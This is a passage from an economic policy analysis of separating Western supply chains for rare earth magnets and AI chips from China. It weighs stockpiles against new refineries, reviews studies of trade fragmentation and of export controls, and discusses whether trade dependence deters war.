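Stockpiling is a cheaper policy for short cutoffs. The IEA puts the net cost of storing a year's exposed imports of magnet rare earths, for all countries outside China, at around $200 million a year. Even on the $20 billion estimate of the damage, a stockpile that prevented 90% of it would pay for itself if the annual chance of a cutoff were at least 1.1%. Stockpiles of 11 high-risk materials would together cost less than $900 million a year.

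The value of new refineries then depends on how much damage they would prevent beyond what a stockpile prevents. In the middle case, a cutoff would still cause $13 billion of damage with a stockpile in place, and new refineries would prevent $9.1 billion of that. They would be worth $8 billion a year only if China cut off supplies almost every year.

The answer changes if a cutoff outlasts the stock. On the same assumptions, each further year would do $520 billion of damage, and the plants would pay for themselves if one such year occurred every 45 years. Manufacturers would have had time to redesign some products by then, so the damage would be lower. But new mines take about eight years to develop, so a country that started building when its stock ran low would be much too late. The case for separate supply therefore depends mostly on long cutoffs, but most disruptions so far have been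 short.

A stockpile also has to be filled before the crisis, largely with Chinese material. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had warned foreign companies against building up stocks.

### What the trade models find and what they miss

Economists have mostly studied much broader separation than this. Their models divide the world into blocs, raise the cost of trade between them, and compare incomes before and after everyone has adjusted.

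In *Geo-economic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (2023), IMF economists put the long-run cost of dividing world trade at between 0.2% and 7% of world output, depending on how far the split goes and how easily buyers can change suppliers. Some countries could lose up to 12% if technology also stopped moving between the two sides. Bolhuis, Chen and Kett (2023), also at the IMF, modelled 136 raw commodities separately, because commodities such as copper and wheat can't replace each other. In their severe case, they found a loss of 2.3% worldwide and over 4% in low-income countries.

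Countries that join neither bloc often do badly. The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) puts their loss of growth at 10.7%, against 6.4% globally. It estimates that fragmentation already costs the world $213 billion to $307 billion a year, roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of world output. That estimate also covers finance and trade between allies, so chip and mineral policies account for only part of the cost.

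The OECD's *Supply Chain Resilience Review* (2025) tested whether producing more at home makes economies more stable. In its model, world trade fell by more than 18% and output by more than 5%, and more than half of the economies became less stable. Foreign suppliers can cause shocks, but they also help economies absorb domestic ones.

These losses overstate the cost of separating only magnets and AI chips, because the scenarios restrict far more trade. The models are also a poor guide to D, the damage from a cutoff, because they usually let buyers adjust fully. In the formula given earlier, losing a small input costs many times more when substitution is hard than when it is easy. Most long-run models are closer to the easy case, but a factory that suddenly runs out of magnets cannot easily replace them. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2019) found that after the 2011 earthquake in Japan,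 American factories owned by Japanese companies cut output almost in proportion to the Japanese parts they were missing.

In *What if? The Effects of a Hard Decoupling from China on the German Economy* (2024), Baqaee, Hinz and colleagues estimated that abruptly ending trade with China would cost Germany around 5% of its income at first and about 1.5% in the long run. A gradual separation would avoid most of the initial loss.

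A sudden loss of supply can also do less damage than people fear. Russia supplied more than half of Germany's gas imports in 2021 and stopped its pipeline deliveries in 2022. Industry leaders had warned of mass closures, but the economy roughly stagnated. However, Germany could buy gas from Norway and liquefied gas delivered by ship, and no comparable market exists for dysprosium.

### American suppliers that lost Chinese customers

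Export controls impose a different cost, which falls on the companies barred from selling. The best study of this cost, *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), matches Chinese organisations on US control lists with their American suppliers. It compares these suppliers, from three years before a listing to three years after, with American firms of similar size in the same industry that sold to unlisted Chinese customers.

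The suppliers dropped listed customers, as the government intended. But they also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese companies that were not on the lists, and started 60% to 68% fewer new ones. They probably feared resale to listed firms or further listings.

They did not find replacements. Over the three years, the number of their American customers did not change significantly, and neither did the share of their customers in Europe or allied Asian countries. Their revenue, profits and employment fell, and banks lent to them on tighter terms, but their capital spending did not fall significantly.

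The researchers also measured how share prices moved from 10 days before each announcement to 20 days after it, allowing for movements in the wider market. The suppliers' shares fell by 2.5%, an average loss of $857 million per company and $130 billion in total. At a 5% return, $130 billion corresponds to about $6.5 billion a year in lost profit.

The comparison is careful, and the two groups had similar trends before the listings. But the customer data come largely from public disclosures, which miss many smaller buyers, and share prices reflect what investors expected at the time. The price data end in 2022, before the AI boom gave some of these suppliers more customers than they could serve. The study also doesn't value any gain in security, so it estimates only the costs of separation.

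Chinese buyers adapted better than American sellers. Listed companies formed new links with Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* describes another study, which found that controls on dual-use technology from 2007 to 2019 led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. Both findings are mostly about older, narrower controls, from a time when Chinese companies could often buy from Europe or Japan instead.

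Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli later found that the losses spread to American mutual funds. Funds more exposed to the affected suppliers had lower and more volatile returns, so some of the cost falls on ordinary savers.

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models what would happen if American chipmakers lost the whole Chinese market. It predicts lower revenue, then less research and fewer jobs, which would eventually weaken the lead that the controls are meant to protect. The doubtful step is from lower revenue to less research. It is more plausible for a toolmaker that earns a third of its income in China than for Nvidia, which has plenty of money and can sell its chips elsewhere.

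### How much supply there will be outside China

Forecasts for 2030 differ greatly by country. Reuters' *US set to narrow its rare earth gap, others not so much* (2025) used IEA data to calculate that the United States would meet about 95% of its own demand for the main magnet rare earths by then, while China would still supply roughly 60% of world demand. Both figures assume that companies finish their projects on time. They cover only four elements and exclude yttrium and samarium.

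Magnet production remains the weakest stage. In countries outside China, the IEA expects existing operations and their planned expansions to meet about 50% of 2035 demand for mined rare earths, 25% for refined rare earths and well under 20% for magnets. Nearly half of the $60 billion would therefore go to refining and about a third to magnet factories. *New rare earth supply falls short of rising global demand* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence also expects shortages to continue, with demand for key rare earths growing about 7% a year to 2030.

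The IEA's *Outlook for key minerals* forecasts that China will still refine around 80% of the world's rare earths in 2035. The IEA also tested what would happen that year if the largest supplier of each mineral dropped out of the market, together with its own demand:

| Mineral | Country removed | Remaining demand that other suppliers could meet |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite, rare earths | China | 35–40% |
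| Nickel | Indonesia | Under 55% |
| Lithium, cobalt | China | 65% |
| Copper | China | Almost all |

Copper does so well because China uses even more than it refines. The forecast and the test both date from 2025, so the outlook for rare earths may have improved a little since.

Advanced economies committed around $65 billion of public finance to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, according to the IEA. But governments have paid out much less than they have promised, and total investment in critical minerals fell by 9% in 2025.

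### Replacing a rival with a single friend

One objection to separation is that it moves risk into the bloc instead of removing it. Since 2010, America's military allies have increased their imports from one another by around 40% relative to their trade with unaligned countries, according to the French Treasury. It warns that less diverse trade could make economies less resilient. Taiwan is the extreme case because it makes most of the world's advanced chips.

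Suppose a country has a 10% chance each year of losing supply from a rival and a 3% chance of losing supply from a friend. Buying everything from the friend is safer than buying everything from the rival, but it still leaves a 3% chance of losing everything. If the country buys half from each, it has a 12.7% chance of losing at least half of its supply, but only a 0.3% chance of losing all of it. On this reasoning, dropping the rival altogether makes a total loss ten times as likely.

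The 0.3% figure assumes the two losses are unrelated. A war over Taiwan could stop supplies of Taiwanese chips and Chinese minerals in the same week, which makes China a poor backup for Taiwan. Using several suppliers inside the bloc would answer the objection better. This costs more, though perhaps not much more for chips. In July 2025 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said chips from TSMC's Arizona factory cost between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan.

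The 2026 conflict in the Middle East showed how far a disruption among friendly suppliers can spread. The region had supplied just under 20% of America's aluminium and a quarter of the world's sulphur. Sulphur shortages led China to limit sulphuric acid exports in May, and acid became the largest production cost for some minerals, the IEA reports. The plants facing higher acid prices included refineries that governments want as alternatives to China's.

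### New plants with Chinese machines and inputs

A second objection is that new plants may still depend on China. The IEA finds that only one or two companies supply the specialised equipment for making ultra-high-purity gallium and the chips made from it, and only a handful outside China supply equipment for graphite. Some equipment for rare earths takes years to arrive. South Korea is the main producer of battery materials outside China, but it still imports from China the precursor compounds its factories use to make battery cathodes.

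Depending on China for machines is less serious than depending on it for materials. A magnet factory with Chinese presses can keep working through a cutoff until something important breaks, while a factory that uses Chinese oxide stops when its stock runs out. If 40% of the new plants' material still came from China, r would fall from 70% to 42%, and the middle case would break even with one cutoff about every 7 years instead of every 11. Using Chinese machines would hardly change r in a short cutoff, but restrictions on buying them could delay the plants for years.

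China can also restrict exports of the substitutes. After the April 2025 controls, many magnet makers began replacing dysprosium and terbium with holmium. China then included holmium in its October package of controls, which is now suspended.

Supporters of separation reply that every industry begins with imported equipment, and that toolmakers will appear once they have customers. This is plausible, and China's magnet industry grew partly this way. But it means governments should count a plant as separate supply only after checking what it buys.

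### Does trade with a rival keep the peace?

The most serious objection to separation is that dependence restrains both sides, so ending it could make war more likely. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) models two governments negotiating over a dispute. Each leader privately knows how much a war would cost their own side. The one who admits to the higher cost has to make a concession, so both have a reason to understate their costs. If both do so too much, the talks fail and they fight.

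Trade affects this bargain in two ways. The more the two sides together would lose from a war, the more likely they are to reach an agreement. If one side would lose more than the other, that side concedes. A country that reduces its dependence on a rival therefore gets better terms when talks succeed and suffers less if war comes, but it also makes war more likely.

The researchers combined this with a model of trade between the United States and China in which substitution between sectors is difficult, with elasticities of 0.5 or less. The estimated cost of war to the United States peaked in 2014 at 14.4% of consumption. Only about 1.3 percentage points of that came from lost trade with China, and most of the rest was direct damage from the war.

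In the model, raising the cost of importing from China by 25% cut Chinese sales to the United States by two-thirds and lowered the chance of settling a dispute peacefully by about 3 percentage points. The best tariff for the United States was 8%, compared with 13% if the government ignored the risk of war. The best tariff was higher in a more dangerous world, but it reached 13% only if more than 40% of disputes already led to war.

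The 3-point figure is not a forecast, because it depends on an assumption about how badly the two governments misread each other. Mayer and colleagues could not measure this, so they chose a value that made peaceful settlement only just certain in 2018. From that starting point, any fall in the combined cost of war has to raise the risk. They acknowledge that a proper estimate would need diplomatic and intelligence assessments. The simulation also assumes a tax on all Chinese goods, whereas most governments say they want separation only for sensitive ones.

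The historical evidence is not much firmer. Oneal and Russett (1997) found that pairs of countries with more trade relative to their GDP had fewer military disputes. Barbieri (1996) instead measured each partner's share of a country's total trade and found that close ties made disputes more likely. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) found that trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, while trade with everyone else raises it, because each can then manage without the other. That last finding would count against diversification. But countries that expect to fight tend to trade less beforehand, which makes cause and effect hard to separate, and wars between great powers are too rare for statistical studies to support firm conclusions.

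Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether trade prevents war. Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914, and Europe's purchases of Russian gas did not prevent the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Those purchases may even have encouraged it, if Moscow expected dependent customers not to respond. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 after losing access to American oil, which suggests that a government may fight because it expects to be cut off.

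That last case applies more to chip controls than to mineral projects. A refinery in Texas takes away some of China's customers but doesn't deprive China of anything it needs. Chip controls do, and they may also reduce what China would lose in a war over Taiwan, since it already can't freely buy the best chips made there. The effect is probably small for now because China still imports large quantities of simpler chips from Taiwan, but it would grow if Chinese factories learned to replace those imports.
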